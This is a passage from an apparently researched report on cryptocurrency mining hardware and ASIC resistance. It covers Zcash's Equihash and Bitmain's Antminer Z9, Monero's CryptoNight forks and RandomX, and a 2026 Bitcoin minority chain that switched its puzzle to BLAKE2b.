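### The Antminer Z9

Bitmain announced the Antminer Z9 mini on 3 May 2018, according to CoinDesk's *Bitmain's Latest Crypto ASIC Can Mine Zcash* (2018). It was the first specialized Equihash miner offered for sale, one year and six months after Zcash began using the algorithm. Scrypt and X11 went much longer before specialized miners for them were sold.

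Bitmain's Z9 mini cost $1,999 and made 10,000 solutions per second on 300 watts. *Bitmain Antminer Z9 Mini* (Masnavi, 2018) compares it with Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, which made 680 on 250 watts. By those figures, the Z9 mini did 12 times as much work per joule. Matching its speed would have taken 15 cards costing about $10,000, so it also did five times as much work per dollar of hardware. *Constructing an Adversary Solver for Equihash* (Bai, Gao and colleagues) puts the best graphics cards and software at about 4 solutions per joule, which reduces the energy advantage to 8 times. In September Bitmain released the full-size Z9, which had 48 chips, each faster than a GTX 1080 Ti. MiningBoard's *Bitmain Antminer Z9* lists it at 42,000 solutions per second and 970 watts, or 11 times as many solutions per joule as the best graphics cards.

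The early advantage was thus at the bottom of Solar Designer's range for energy and below it for price. It was smaller than scrypt's (about 40) and much larger than Ethash's (1.5), and it was large enough to justify developing a custom chip for a coin of Zcash's size. Over a year, with electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a GTX 1080 Ti cost about $780 to buy and run, 5.4 times as much as the $145 for the equivalent share of a Z9 mini. At that ratio, a chip that cost $6.45 million to engineer would pay off after displacing $7.9 million of GPU mining. Zcash's miners were then collecting very roughly $1.4 million a day.

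John Tromp, who designed a rival memory-intensive puzzle called Cuckoo Cycle, took a Z9 apart and found that it had too little memory, on or beside the chips, to run Equihash with n = 144 and k = 5. In a forum discussion of Alcock and Ren's paper, he wrote that machines like the Z9 had shown how cheaply chip makers can add large amounts of SRAM. Cuckoo Cycle had been advertised as ASIC-resistant, but Tromp now described it as ASIC-friendly.

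### A solver for larger parameters

Tromp's finding suggested that Zcash could shut out the Z9 by enlarging its puzzle. Bai and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, studied how a chip maker would respond and presented a design in February 2019 at NDSS, a computer security conference. The design keeps the data in ordinary external memory, so it works for any parameters, and reduces the custom chip to a small, very efficient sorting machine.

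Graphics cards find matching strings by writing them into tables and reading them back, which takes extra memory accesses. The custom chip instead passes the strings through a chain of cells. Each cell holds one value, compares it with the next to arrive, keeps the smaller and passes the larger on. The list comes out sorted after a single read. Sorting all 2 million of Zcash's strings this way would need 2 million cells and more than a kilowatt, so the design uses 2,048 cells to sort short runs. Two merging stages, each combining 32 runs into one, then produce the full list (2,048 × 32 × 32 = 2,097,152). For n = 144 and k = 5, the list has 33.6 million strings, which the design sorts with 1,024 cells and a third merging stage.

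The chip works on four puzzles at once so no part sits idle. It also ignores any matching pairs beyond the expected number, which simplifies the circuit but loses 17.5% of the solutions at Zcash's settings.

Bai and colleagues simulated the chip's sorting circuits on a 28-nanometre process and added up the power used by all the parts. They did not build the chip, partly because a finished product could have harmed the coins before their developers could react. At 500 MHz, the chip would make 40.6 solutions per second with Zcash's parameters and use 0.75 to 0.78 watts. At n = 144 and k = 5, they estimated 5.6 to 7.0 solutions per joule, compared with about 0.4 for the best graphics cards. From this they projected at least a tenfold advantage for an adversary with enough resources.

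These figures leave out the external memory. Ren and Devadas's estimate of 0.3 nanojoules per byte would add about 10 watts, and the table shows the effect on the result at Zcash's settings.

| Hardware | Solutions per second | Power | Solutions per joule | Relative to best GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best GPUs, 2018 | varies | varies | 4 | 1 |
| Antminer Z9 mini | 10,000 | 300 W | 33 | 8 |
| Antminer Z9 | 42,000 | 970 W | 43 | 11 |
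| Bai and colleagues' chip, without memory power | 40.6 | 0.75–0.78 W | 52–54 | 13 |
| Same chip, with 10 W for memory | 40.6 | 10.8 W | 3.8 | 0.9 |

Bai and colleagues argue that the memory would draw well below 10 watts, because newer memory uses less energy and a mining chip keeps it in constant use. They also compared a 28-nanometre chip with graphics cards made at 12 nanometres, so a chip on the newer process would do better. But a tenfold advantage for the whole machine leaves only about a quarter of a watt for memory, a fortieth of the 10-watt estimate. If memory did take 10 watts at n = 144 and k = 5, the chip would beat a graphics card by only about 25 percent. The tenfold projection is therefore credible for the sorting circuits but doubtful for a complete machine. Ethash's history supports this, since custom chips that relied on external memory gained little. The Z9 did reach about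 a tenfold advantage in practice, because Zcash's puzzle was small enough to fit on the chip.

### Zcash keeps its puzzle and Bitcoin Gold changes

After the Z9 announcement, many miners felt cheated because they had bought graphics cards believing that Equihash would keep custom chips out. Zooko Wilcox, who led the Zcash company, apologized for letting people think it had promised permanent resistance. Wilcox had always doubted that resistance could last, and wrote that it would "almost certainly become impossible given enough scale and enough years".

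The Zcash Foundation, a separate non-profit, announced on 8 May 2018 that it would develop ASIC resistance as an option while researching whether it was worthwhile (acityinohio, 2018, *The Zcash Foundation's Role in the Zcash ASIC Resistance Debate*). It then asked its governance panel whether to prioritize resistance. The panel voted 45 to 19 against, a result announced on 28 June at a conference in Montreal (CoinDesk, 2018, *Zcash Votes Against ASIC Resistance In Boon for Big Miners*). Only 64 people voted, so the result is better evidence of what Zcash's active participants wanted than of what its users or miners wanted. Zcash kept Equihash, while Monero was replacing its own puzzle to get rid of custom chips.

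Bitcoin Gold, a 2017 offshoot of Bitcoin meant for graphics-card miners, used the same Equihash settings as Zcash. Its co-founder Martin Kuvandzhiev responded to Bitmain's announcement by promising a hard fork that would make the Z9 useless for mining the coin. Later in May, before Bitmain had shipped any Z9 minis, an attacker gained a majority of Bitcoin Gold's hash rate and spent the same coins twice at exchanges. In July the network changed its Equihash settings to n = 144 and k = 5.

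The timing leaves it unclear what hardware the attacker used. Bai and colleagues mention a belief that custom machines took part, which would have been ones that Bitmain or someone else was running privately, but graphics cards were also available for rent. Either way, Bitcoin Gold was vulnerable because it used the same puzzle as Zcash, which attracted far more hardware. A small part of that hardware was enough to overwhelm Bitcoin Gold. Changing the puzzle's parameters kept out machines built for Zcash, but anyone who could gather enough graphics cards could still attack.

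ZenCash, another coin with Zcash's settings, announced plans to make the same change. Its developers worried that Bitmain could gain a majority and then block upgrades. They estimated that the larger parameters would raise the ideal amount of memory from about 512 MB to 2.5 GB, but called the change a short-term fix, since any coin that grows popular will attract more chip makers. Two people who commented on the announcement made further claims about Bitmain without offering proof. A miner thought that a fork would suit the company, which could sell its obsolete machines to the public and mine privately with new ones, and a GPU farm owner suspected that it had already been mining Equihash in secret for months.

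### Do custom miners make a coin safer?

Wilcox's case for custom miners began with a trade-off. Mining on ordinary hardware helps a young currency by spreading new coins among many people. But custom machines give their owners a stake in the coin, which might eventually matter more for resisting attacks.

Suppose an attacker needs a million solutions per second. That takes 100 Z9 minis, which cost $200,000, or about 1,470 GTX 1080 Ti cards, which cost around $1 million. The cards' higher price deters attackers less than it seems to, because an attacker can sell the cards to gamers afterward or rent them for an afternoon. Renting costs somewhat more than the cards would earn by mining, and the attacker recovers most of that from the attack's block rewards. If a successful attack destroys confidence in the coin, an attacker who bought Z9 minis loses most of the $200,000, while one who rented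 cards loses nothing on hardware.

Bitcoin offers some support for this argument. In 2014, one of its mining pools, a group of miners who combine their machines and share the rewards, reached 51% of the hash rate. Bai and colleagues recount that the leading pools met and agreed on a plan to spread mining power more widely, but add that most smaller networks are not mature enough to do the same. Supporters of custom chips also point out that the chips keep out botnets, networks of hijacked home computers whose operators mine without paying for hardware or electricity.

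Owners of custom machines can also rent them out, as iBeLink's first X11 customers did on NiceHash, which weakens the argument. Each owner controls too little of the network to worry that one rental might ruin the coin, and the renter has no stake in it. The argument also assumes that the machines have no other use, but a Z9 can mine any coin with Zcash's parameters. Its owner cares a lot about Zcash's survival but very little about that of a smaller coin with the same puzzle. Accepting custom miners therefore protects the largest coin on a puzzle better than the others, which helps to explain why Zcash and Bitcoin Gold chose differently.

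The remaining objection concerns who gets the machines. Bitmain limited the Z9 mini to one per customer to stop a few rich miners from buying them all, but it could lift that limit at any time. A manufacturer that mines with its own chips may have good reason to protect the coin, but users then depend on that company's judgment.

### Zcash mining since the vote

Bitmain kept improving its Equihash machines. It rated the Antminer Z15 Pro, released in 2023, at 840,000 solutions per second on 2,780 watts. That is about 300 solutions per joule, some 75 times as many as the best graphics cards of 2018 produced. Graphics cards also improved, and on Ethash a tuned RTX 3060 Ti did about three times as much work per joule as the RX 580 of 2018. If the gain on Equihash was similar, the Z15 Pro was around 25 times as efficient as the newer cards, well inside Solar Designer's range.

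MiningBoard's index lists the original Z9 as earning $1.74 a day while using $2.33 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so it is profitable only where power is cheap. At the same revenue per unit of hashrate, a GTX 1080 Ti would earn 3 cents a day and use 60 cents of electricity, while a Z15 Pro would earn about $28 a day after electricity.

Zcash mining now attracts large investors. On 6 October, Fortitude Mining's *Fortitude Secures Priority Supply Allocation for BITMAIN’s Next-Generation Zcash Mining Equipment* (2026) announced a letter of intent with Bitmain and a non-binding $100 million purchase commitment. The investment group DCG is helping to finance Fortitude with a larger credit facility. If the purchase goes ahead, Fortitude alone will spend about 15 times what Khazraee and colleagues estimated it would cost to engineer a 16-nanometre Bitcoin chip, though a chip on a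 newer process would cost more to design. The priority allocation would also give Fortitude the new machines early, when they earn the most.

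## Monero's repeated changes of algorithm, 2018 to 2019

Monero, like Zcash, is a currency built for private payments, but its developers took the opposite approach to custom mining chips. In February 2018 they promised to change the mining puzzle at every scheduled upgrade, twice a year, so that a chip built for one version would soon be useless. They did this three times, then replaced the policy with a completely new puzzle. The policy was meant to reduce W in the break-even condition, the work a chip can do before it becomes obsolete.

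### A scratchpad the size of a cache

Monero launched in April 2014 with CryptoNight, a puzzle from CryptoNote, the software that Monero's founders had copied. Monero Project's *CryptoNight* describes one attempt.

1. The miner hashes the block summary and counter with Keccak and uses AES encryption to stretch the result into about 2 MiB of pseudo-random data, the scratchpad.
2. The miner runs a short loop 524,288 times. Each pass reads from the scratchpad at an address that depends on earlier passes, works on the data with AES, a multiplication, an addition and an exclusive-or, and writes back to the scratchpad.
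3. The miner combines the whole scratchpad with the Keccak output and hashes it with one of four functions. Two bits of the data decide which one.

Monero's mining algorithm was designed to run well on ordinary processors (CPUs). Intel's chips had built-in AES circuits, fast 64-bit multipliers and about 2 MiB of L3 cache (the largest memory on the processor) for each core. In 2018 people still mined Monero on both CPUs and graphics cards.

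CryptoNight's scratchpad is 16 times as large as Litecoin's scrypt array, but that is still small for a custom chip. Percival's estimate for a 130-nanometre process implies that 2 MiB of SRAM takes up 42 mm². If area shrinks with the square of the feature size, the same memory takes up about 2 mm² at 28 nanometres, so dozens of scratchpads fit on one chip. Monero could not easily have made the scratchpad much larger, because with CryptoNight, as with scrypt, checking a solution takes as much work as one attempt at finding it. Monero's documentation already lists this as a weakness, since an attacker can keep other computers busy by sending them false solutions.

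In early March 2018, three years and eleven months after Monero's launch, Baikal, the maker of an early X11 machine, advertised the Giant N, the first specialized CryptoNight miner offered for sale. That holding time was longer than for Bitcoin's puzzle, scrypt, X11, Ethash or Equihash. It overstates how long CryptoNight resisted specialized hardware, however, because other machines had almost certainly been mining in private for months.

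Baikal claimed that its machine was 25 times faster than a graphics card. BitMEX estimated that a Monero ASIC was about 88 times as energy-efficient as a card, using 22,000 attempts per second for the ASIC and 100 for the card. Both speeds look about ten times too low, so the errors roughly cancel. Bitmain advertised 220,000 attempts per second for its Antminer X3, and good cards made perhaps 1,000 to 2,000. At BitMEX's power figures of 500 watts for the ASIC and 200 for the card, those speeds give an advantage of 44 to 88 times. Monero's algorithm therefore resisted ASICs no better than scrypt, where the advantage was 40, even though it used more memory.

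### Machines that nobody was selling

Monero's hash rate rose from 60 MH/s in March 2017 to more than 750 MH/s in February 2018, doubling in the last three months, according to HackerNoon's *Opportunistic investigation of Monero miners during March 2018 network update*. The growth alone was weak evidence for the hidden ASICs that people suspected, because Monero's price had risen from about $12 to about $500, which gave ordinary miners good reason to join. Nobody could identify the source of 77% of the hash rate. Some of it came from private pools and some from botnets, which favoured Monero because hijacked home computers could mine it well.

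The promised change of puzzle offered a way to test for ASICs. Ordinary miners could switch by updating their software, while a chip with the old puzzle wired in would drop off the network. The HackerNoon article set out the test before the fork. A dip in mining power lasting hours or days would mean only that some miners had updated late. Redesigning a chip takes months, so a drop that persisted five to ten days after the fork would point to ASICs.

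Monero forked on 6 April 2018. Its hash rate fell from 1,030 to 158 MH/s and recovered to about 480 within three days, according to CryptoSlate's *Analysis Suggests that 85 Percent of Monero Network is Dominated by ASICs*. The lowest point implies that ASICs had supplied 85% of the hash rate, and the recovered level implies 53%. The true share is probably between the two, because the recovery included both miners who updated late and graphics-card owners who returned once mining paid better.

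Another sign came from the old chain, which people who rejected the fork kept running as Monero Original. Its coins were worth less than Monero's, but BitMEX found that it had a higher hash rate. Graphics-card owners had good reason to mine the more valuable coin, so most of the old chain's hash rate must have come from machines that could mine little else.

David Vorick, lead developer of the storage network Sia, heard from industry sources that secret ASIC mining of Monero began in early 2017 and made up more than half of the hash rate for almost a year. *ASICs and Mining Centralization* (2018), a post on DSHR's Blog, quotes his account. The account is secondhand, and Sia was developing its own mining chips, but the size of the April drop fits what he heard. Vorick also thought it safe to assume that every coin paying miners more than $20 million a year had secret ASICs or soon would, which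 Bitmain called a "conspiracy theory", according to CoinDesk (2018).

Mining in secret would have been very profitable. Monero issued about 3,400 coins a day in April 2018, worth at least $150 each, so a group with half the hash rate would have collected about $255,000 a day. Sia's developers estimated that Bitmain had spent less than $10 million bringing a comparable machine, the Antminer A3 for Sia, to market. Monero mining at that rate would have earned back $10 million in under six weeks.

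The manufacturers' timing also looks suspicious. Baikal advertised its miner about a month after Monero announced the change, and Bitmain and two other sellers followed within days. These three could not deliver until after the fork, when their machines would no longer mine Monero. A company that had been mining privately would have had good reason to sell then.

### Patterns in the winning numbers

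Every Monero block records the nonce, a counter value between 0 and 2^32, that solved its puzzle. Any nonce is as likely to win as any other, so the winning nonces should be spread evenly if miners try them evenly. However, different mining programs and machines start counting from different values, so a plot of winning nonces over time shows bands.

The pseudonymous analyst MoneroCrusher found that some dense bands in the nonces vanished at the April fork. Coin Metrics' *State of the Network* (2019) found that the patterns had appeared just as mining difficulty rose sharply. Together, these findings are stronger evidence than the bands alone, since Bitcoin's nonces also contain an unexplained pattern.

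Coin Metrics also applied the method to Ethereum. One bit of the Ethereum nonce had been 1 about half the time, as expected by chance. In mid-March 2018 it began to be 0 increasingly often, a few weeks before Bitmain announced the Antminer E3 and four months before the first promised delivery. Bitmain or someone else may therefore have been running Ethash machines before the public could order them, though a change in mining software could have had the same effect.

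### Three forks in eleven months

| Fork | Change to the puzzle | Effect on the network | Next sign of ASICs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2018 | A very small tweak | 1,030 to 158 MH/s, then about 480 | Late December 2018 |
| 18 October 2018 | Four times the memory traffic, plus division and square roots | Some drop in difficulty | Late December 2018, about ten weeks later |
| 9 March 2019 | Some instructions generated pseudo-randomly | 1,300 to 210 MH/s | None reported by late October 2019 |

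notfx summed up the April change as flipping a bit. That was enough to shut out the ASICs.

The October change was larger. According to *Cryptonight variant 2*, a copy of the code in the archive of another coin, Wownero, each memory access now used a full 64-byte cache line instead of 16 bytes, which quadrupled the demand for bandwidth. The loop also gained an integer division followed by a square root, both of which are slow even on a custom chip. Coin Metrics found that this fork, unlike the other two, did not interrupt any existing nonce pattern, so there were probably few ASICs left for it to remove.

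New specialized machines appeared about ten weeks later. Their makers now had them choose nonces at random, but ordinary Monero miners choose nonces slightly unevenly, so the new machines stood out because their nonces were too evenly distributed. In February, LPX (2019) pointed out in *The Monero Network May Be Showing Signs of an Imminent Attack* that hash rate was rising while profitability fell. There was no price boom like that of 2017 to attract ordinary miners, and falling income should have driven graphics cards away. Difficulty had grown by 93% in 30 days, according to CriptoNoticias (2019).

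On 7 February 2019, MoneroCrusher published an estimate that about 5,400 ASICs were producing 85.2% of the network's hashrate, which had reached 810 million attempts per second. That is about 128,000 attempts per second per machine, a little over half the speed Bitmain had advertised for the X3 on the easier original puzzle.

Ten weeks is very little time to design and manufacture a chip. But the developers had to publish each change before the fork so that miners could update, which let chip makers read the code early. Chip makers may also have made some parts of their chips programmable.

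Monero's developers responded with another fork on 9 March. Brave New Coin quotes their aim as "to curb the ASICs currently present on the network". The new version, CryptoNight-R, generated some of its instructions pseudo-randomly, which made it much harder to wire the whole loop into a chip in advance.

Monero's hash rate fell by 83%, from 1,300 to 210 MH/s, according to CryptoGlobe's *Monero's Hashrate Plummets Over 80% After Hard Fork Curbs ASIC Mining* (2019). Binance put the drop at roughly 70% over two days. Estimates differ because analysts can't observe hash rate directly and have to calculate it from difficulty and the time between blocks. The average block time jumped from two minutes to more than ten on 10 March, which implies that less than a fifth of the earlier hash rate remained. Block times returned to normal after about 36 hours. Income per unit of hash rate rose by more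 than 200% for people mining with CPUs and graphics cards.

### What the strategy cost

Frequent changes did hurt manufacturers. About ten weeks passed between the first signs of the second wave of ASICs and the March fork. Monero was then paying miners roughly $110,000 a day, so even with 85% of the hash rate throughout, the ASICs' owners would have collected about $6.5 million before electricity. If the chips cost about as much to develop as the A3, their makers probably lost money. They may have expected more revenue, because Monero's price had roughly halved since October.

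At least one manufacturer tried Monero again before the end of 2018, despite the losses. In March of that year, Monero developer binaryFate had doubted that any would "want to give a try at monero again" in the foreseeable future, as cryptonewz (2018) reported.

When a manufacturer sells its machines openly, it alerts the developers, who can then change the algorithm. The policy therefore rewards companies that keep their chips secret and mine with them, which is worse for the network than an open market. In *PoW change and key reuse*, dEBRYUNE and dnaleor (2018) had justified resisting ASICs mainly as a defence against concentration. They feared that a government could make the few chip manufacturers add a remote kill switch, or license miners and then dictate which transactions they processed. Yet if Vorick and MoneroCrusher were right, hidden owners twice held a majority of Monero's hash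 rate and could have reversed payments while they did.

Choosing each change is also a decision that can be worth millions to a chip maker. crypto.news' *Monero's Scheduled Upgrade to Soon Reveal the Extent of 'Secretive' ASIC Mining* reported fears that a developer might collude with a manufacturer and pick a change that would leave its machines working. There is no evidence that this happened at Monero. Sia's developers openly did something similar. Bitmain's A3 had reached the market before their own machine, the Obelisk SC1, and on 1 October 2018 they changed Sia's rules in a way that disabled every ASIC except the Obelisk.

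Small changes also favour hardware that its owner can reconfigure, such as the FPGAs used to mine Ravencoin. BitMEX suspected that the Antminer E3 contained a flexible chip, and expected such chips to eventually beat graphics cards on almost any puzzle. Communities would then have to accept either ordinary ASICs or these more sophisticated chips, which even fewer companies could make.

The changes were also hard to review in time. CryptoNight had already received little outside scrutiny, and every change risked introducing a shortcut that only its discoverer would know about. In 2019, the new puzzle went live only 30 days after MoneroCrusher's analysis. In its official notice, the Monero Project moved the upgrade forward by about a month, citing security fixes, while the stable software was still up to a week from release. Everyone who used Monero had to install that software.

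The network was also easier to attack right after each fork, because an attacker had less hash rate to exceed. The changes were not always unanimous, and the April 2018 fork left behind several rival coins, though the March 2019 fork produced none.

Monero's developers had never treated the tweaks as a permanent answer. In February 2018 they conceded that ASICs might be inevitable and promised to keep researching other puzzles. By early 2019 they had seen custom chips return within ten weeks of a fairly substantial change, and continuing to tweak the algorithm would have meant more rushed upgrades with no obvious end. On 30 November 2019 they replaced CryptoNight with RandomX, which runs random programs that exercise many parts of a CPU, according to Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019).

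### A Bitcoin chain that changed its puzzle

In August 2026 a small group of Bitcoin users changed their puzzle for a different reason. They had adopted temporary rules, known as BIP 110, to restrict data storage in Bitcoin transactions. On 8 August their software began requiring miners to signal support for the rules. Nearly all miners ignored the requirement, and the blockchain split. In *Draft BIP*, the developer Luke Dashjr regards the minority chain as the real Bitcoin and calls the majority's an altcoin.

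The minority chain kept about 0.15% of the hash rate. The split came at the first block of one of Bitcoin's 2,016-block difficulty periods, so at that rate the chain needed about 25 years to reach its next difficulty adjustment. Monero, which recalculates difficulty after every block, had recovered from its forks in days.

Dashjr gives two further reasons for abandoning SHA-256. The first is that the miners who had left could point their ASICs back at the minority chain and overwhelm it whenever they liked. The second is that a technique called ASICBoost lets specialized hardware skip part of the SHA-256 work, which benefits whoever controls the shortcut. The first reason is much stronger, since ASICBoost had been public for a decade and Bitcoin had not changed its puzzle in response.

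The replacement was BLAKE2b, another hash function that needs almost no memory. The first block under the new rules had to include a New York Post headline dated 30 August, and the developers cut the difficulty by a factor of about four million. Existing SHA-256 machines cannot compute BLAKE2b, so practically all of them stayed on the majority chain.

Specialized hardware for BLAKE2b already existed, however. Sia uses the same function, and Bitmain had announced the A3 miner for it more than eight years earlier, as Crypto Mining Blog reported at the time. MiningBoard's *Blake2B-Sia* listed 22 compatible miners in June 2026. At its starting difficulty, the new chain needs about 217 trillion attempts per second to produce a block every ten minutes. Around 270 A3s, each making roughly 815 billion attempts per second, could supply that, whereas it would take tens of thousands of graphics cards.

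Dashjr wrote that the change would allow "a new miner set" to take over. Owners of Sia machines can join it only if their hardware can process the new block format. The draft allows different hardware interfaces to use different input formats, perhaps to accommodate these machines. If the machines work, their owners stand to gain most of the hash rate, and the chain will be as exposed as Bitcoin Gold was before its 2018 attack.

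## Monero's RandomX, 2019 to 2026

Monero replaced CryptoNight with RandomX on 30 November 2019, at block 1,978,433. FXStreet's *XMR/USD ignores the hard fork activated on Monero network* (2019) reported that the developers expected the new algorithm to stop FPGAs and ASICs from mining on the network. Bitmain began selling a specialized miner less than four years later. But that machine did less work per joule than a good laptop processor, and its successor is perhaps two to five times as efficient as an ordinary desktop computer.

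### A job for which the CPU is already the custom chip

RandomX's designers built their puzzle around the CPU, whereas scrypt, X11 and Ethash each use a fixed computation that is demanding in some way. RandomX makes miners run programs that nobody has seen before, much like the random contracts that Buterin considered for Ethereum. An efficient mining chip therefore needs many of the same circuits as a CPU, and Intel and AMD have spent decades improving those circuits.

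Georghiades and colleagues built HashCore on the same idea. They observed that processor makers tune their products to standard benchmarks such as SPEC CPU 2017, which in effect makes a CPU an ASIC for those benchmarks. HashCore therefore generates small random programs, called widgets, that imitate the benchmarks' mix of instructions, branches and memory use. It hashes the input before running the widgets and the output afterwards, and they proved that the whole function is collision-resistant whatever the widgets do. RandomX's designers instead listed the parts of a CPU and wrote an instruction set to keep as many of them busy as possible.

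RandomX's designers also considered targeting graphics cards, as ProgPoW does, but decided against it. The RandomX design document explains that more people own CPUs, and that different makes of CPU share a large set of well-documented instructions. Nvidia and AMD graphics cards don't have the same integer multiplication instruction, and getting full speed from them may require the manufacturer's closed-source software.

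### One attempt, step by step

The RandomX specification describes a simulated computer with its own simple instruction set. One attempt runs as follows.

1. The miner hashes the block summary and counter with BLAKE2b and, as in CryptoNight, uses the result to fill a 2 MiB scratchpad.
2. The miner generates a program of 256 random instructions. Each one is 8 bytes long, and the designers chose the encoding so that any 8 bytes form a valid instruction. Generating a program therefore only means filling a buffer with random data.
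3. The CPU translates the program into its own machine code and runs it 2,048 times in a loop. On each pass it reads the scratchpad about 39 times, writes to it about 16 times, and fetches 64 bytes from a separate dataset of 2,080 MiB.
4. The miner hashes the contents of the registers, the processor's small working stores. The result is the seed for the next program. Steps 2 to 4 run eight times.
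5. The miner condenses the scratchpad into a short fingerprint, hashes it together with the registers and compares the result with the target.

Each attempt executes about 4.2 million instructions and reads the dataset 16,384 times. It takes 1.6 milliseconds on one core of AMD's Ryzen 7 1700, a 2017 desktop processor, and running the programs takes up 92.5% of that time.

The designers matched the details of RandomX to real processors. The scratchpad fits in a CPU's cache, and programs use its fastest part three times as often as the next fastest, to match the delays of real caches. The instructions include double-precision arithmetic in all four standard rounding modes. Each program needs only one slow division, at the start, so a chip maker has to include a divider but gains nothing from making it fast.

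CPUs devote a lot of area and energy to predicting which way a program will branch, but RandomX's designers admitted that they had found no way to make use of the branch predictor. Any branch that is predictable enough to guess is also predictable enough for a custom chip to remove in advance. RandomX's branches jump once in 256 times, so always guessing "no jump" is nearly perfect, and a custom chip can leave the predictor out.

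To measure the value of the other parts, the designers simulated ten processors. The simplest, which starts at most one instruction per clock cycle and stops at every branch, took 293 cycles for one pass through a program. The most complex, which runs several instructions at once, reorders them and works ahead past branches, took 64. These figures measure speed, but a mining chip doesn't need each attempt to be fast. Bitcoin's chips get their advantage from huge numbers of slow units. In RandomX, though, every attempt in progress needs its own 2 MiB of scratchpad, and a slow core occupies that memory for longer, which limits how far a designer can trade speed for more units.

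### Keeping the dataset off the chip

RandomX has two stated goals: preventing a single-chip ASIC and minimizing the efficiency advantage of specialized hardware. The size of its dataset serves the first goal. The designers estimated that a chip could hold more than 512 MiB of SRAM on a 16-nanometre process and more than 2 GiB at 7 nanometres. They therefore wanted a dataset of at least 4 GiB, but settled for 2,080 MiB because other computers on the network also have to check the results. They thought a single chip with that much memory was possible in theory but doubtful in practice.

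Computers that only check blocks use a "light mode" like Ethash's. They keep a 256 MiB cache and make eight random reads from it to rebuild each piece of the dataset they need. Checking an attempt this way takes 14.8 milliseconds on the Ryzen 7 1700, the same time as checking a CryptoNight attempt. At that speed, a new node could check 100,000 blocks, the number used in the Litecoin comparison, in about 25 minutes.

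Because the 256 MiB cache fits on a chip, RandomX has to guard against the "light evaluation" attack that ProgPoW's auditors described, and it does this by making light mode use a lot of energy. Between cache reads, the miner has to run SuperscalarHash, a function the designers filled with multiplications to consume power. Rebuilding one 64-byte piece takes 1,240 multiplications, which the designers estimate use about as much energy as fetching the piece from external memory. A whole attempt in light mode takes 20 million multiplications, nearly five times the number of operations in the programs themselves. A smaller cache doesn't help the miner, because halving it multiplies the computation needed for the missing part by 3,423 in the best known attack.

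### Why a miner can't pick the easy programs

Because random programs differ, a chip maker could leave out an instruction that is hard to implement, then generate programs until it found one that didn't use that instruction. Generating a program takes almost no computation compared with running it.

An early version of the RandomX design document gives the example of CFROUND, the instruction that changes how the processor rounds fractions. On average one instruction in 256 is a CFROUND, so a program of 256 instructions contains none with probability (255/256)^256, or about 37%. If an attempt consisted of one program, a chip without CFROUND would throw away 63% of the candidates and run the rest.

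A chip that omits the circuits for three rounding modes can't run programs that contain CFROUND. With eight programs in a chain, the chip can choose only the first, because each later program depends on the output of the one before it. The chance that all seven later programs are free of CFROUND is 0.37^7, about 0.0009, or once in 1,100 attempts. Each failure wastes 1.58 programs on average. The chip therefore runs 1,734 programs for every result, compared with 8 for an honest miner, so its hash rate falls more than 216-fold.

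The later design document describes a less extreme case, a chip that can't run a quarter of programs but runs the others 50% faster.

| Programs per attempt | Programs the chip runs per result | Speed relative to an honest miner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 27 | 0.44 |

The protection is weaker when the feature a chip lacks is rarely used. By the same arithmetic, a chip that fails on one program in 100 loses only about 3.5% of its speed. Whitefire990 proposed this approach for X16R, where a designer could ignore the rarest orders. RandomX prevents it by making every instruction common enough that even one filling a single slot in 256 appears in most programs.

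Four security firms reviewed the RandomX code in 2019. Trail of Bits found that one of the generators mixed its data with a single round of AES, which was not enough to spread changes through the output. It rated the problem low in severity because an attacker would have needed a similar weakness in almost every other step. The developers responded by adding a four-round generator for producing programs. X41 D-Sec's *RandomX Audit* (2019) devoted a chapter to whether the puzzle could be built in hardware. Quarkslab's *Security audit of Monero RandomX*, the last of the four, found no significant way to speed up the computation, even by approximating it, but no audit could settle how efficient a custom chip would be.

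### The Antminer X5 and X9

Bitmain introduced the Antminer X5 in September 2023, according to CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure*. RandomX's holding time, from its launch to the first specialized miner offered for sale, was therefore about three years and nine months, slightly shorter than CryptoNight's. RandomX was no improvement by this measure, which does not account for the size of the specialized miner's advantage.

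Bitmain rates the X5 at 212,000 attempts per second on 1,350 watts, or 157 per joule. The Antminer X9, which went on sale in December 2025 for delivery from mid-2026, is rated at a million attempts per second on 2,472 watts, or 405 per joule.

The best CPU figures come from SChernykh's *RandomX v2 testing* (2026), a set of benchmarks by a developer of Monero mining software. Across several generations of chips, efficiency depends as much on the power limit as on the chip. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X makes 95 attempts per joule at full power (285 watts) and 199 when limited to 100 watts, where it keeps almost three-quarters of its speed. AMD processors from 2019 onward range from 95 to 318 attempts per joule, while older AMD chips and the Intel ones range from 41 to 122.

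These figures count only the processor's power draw. A mining computer also uses power for its memory and fans and loses some in the power supply, all of which Bitmain's rating for a complete machine should include. RandomX's main designer, tevador, measured 140 watts at the wall for a computer whose processor had a limit of 88 watts. The last column of the table adds the difference, 52 watts, to each CPU's power draw. This is somewhat unfair to the CPUs, because tevador's computer had a graphics card that a mining machine wouldn't need.

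| Hardware | Attempts per second | Power | Attempts per joule | X9's advantage | X9's advantage with 52 W added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 9 7945HX (laptop chip) | 19,715 | 62 W | 318 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Ryzen 9 9950X, limited | 19,912 | 100 W | 199 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Antminer X5 | 212,000 | 1,350 W | 157 | 2.6 | complete machine |
| Ryzen 9 5950X | 14,746 | 126 W | 117 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Ryzen 9 9950X, full power | 27,186 | 285 W | 95 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
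| Intel Core i9-12900K | 8,644 | 125 W | 69 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Antminer X9 | 1,000,000 | 2,472 W | 405 | 1 | complete machine |

By these figures, the 7945HX, a laptop chip already on sale when Bitmain introduced the X5, did twice as much work per joule as the X5. It was still slightly ahead with 52 watts added to its power draw. The X9 is more efficient than every CPU in the list. It is about two or three times as efficient as a well-tuned modern computer and about five times as efficient as a modern desktop at factory settings.

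Advertisements for mining machines tend to use larger numbers, some of which can be true but misleading. One X9 is as fast as fifty 9950X processors each limited to 100 watts, but the fifty processors use only twice as much power, or three times as much counting the rest of each computer. The X9 is ten times as efficient only when compared with something like AMD's Threadripper 1920X, a 2017 chip that makes 41 attempts per joule.

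These figures don't cleanly measure the advantage of specialization, which requires comparing chips from the same manufacturing generation. If Bitmain used an older process than AMD, its chip design is better than the table suggests.

### The price of the hardware

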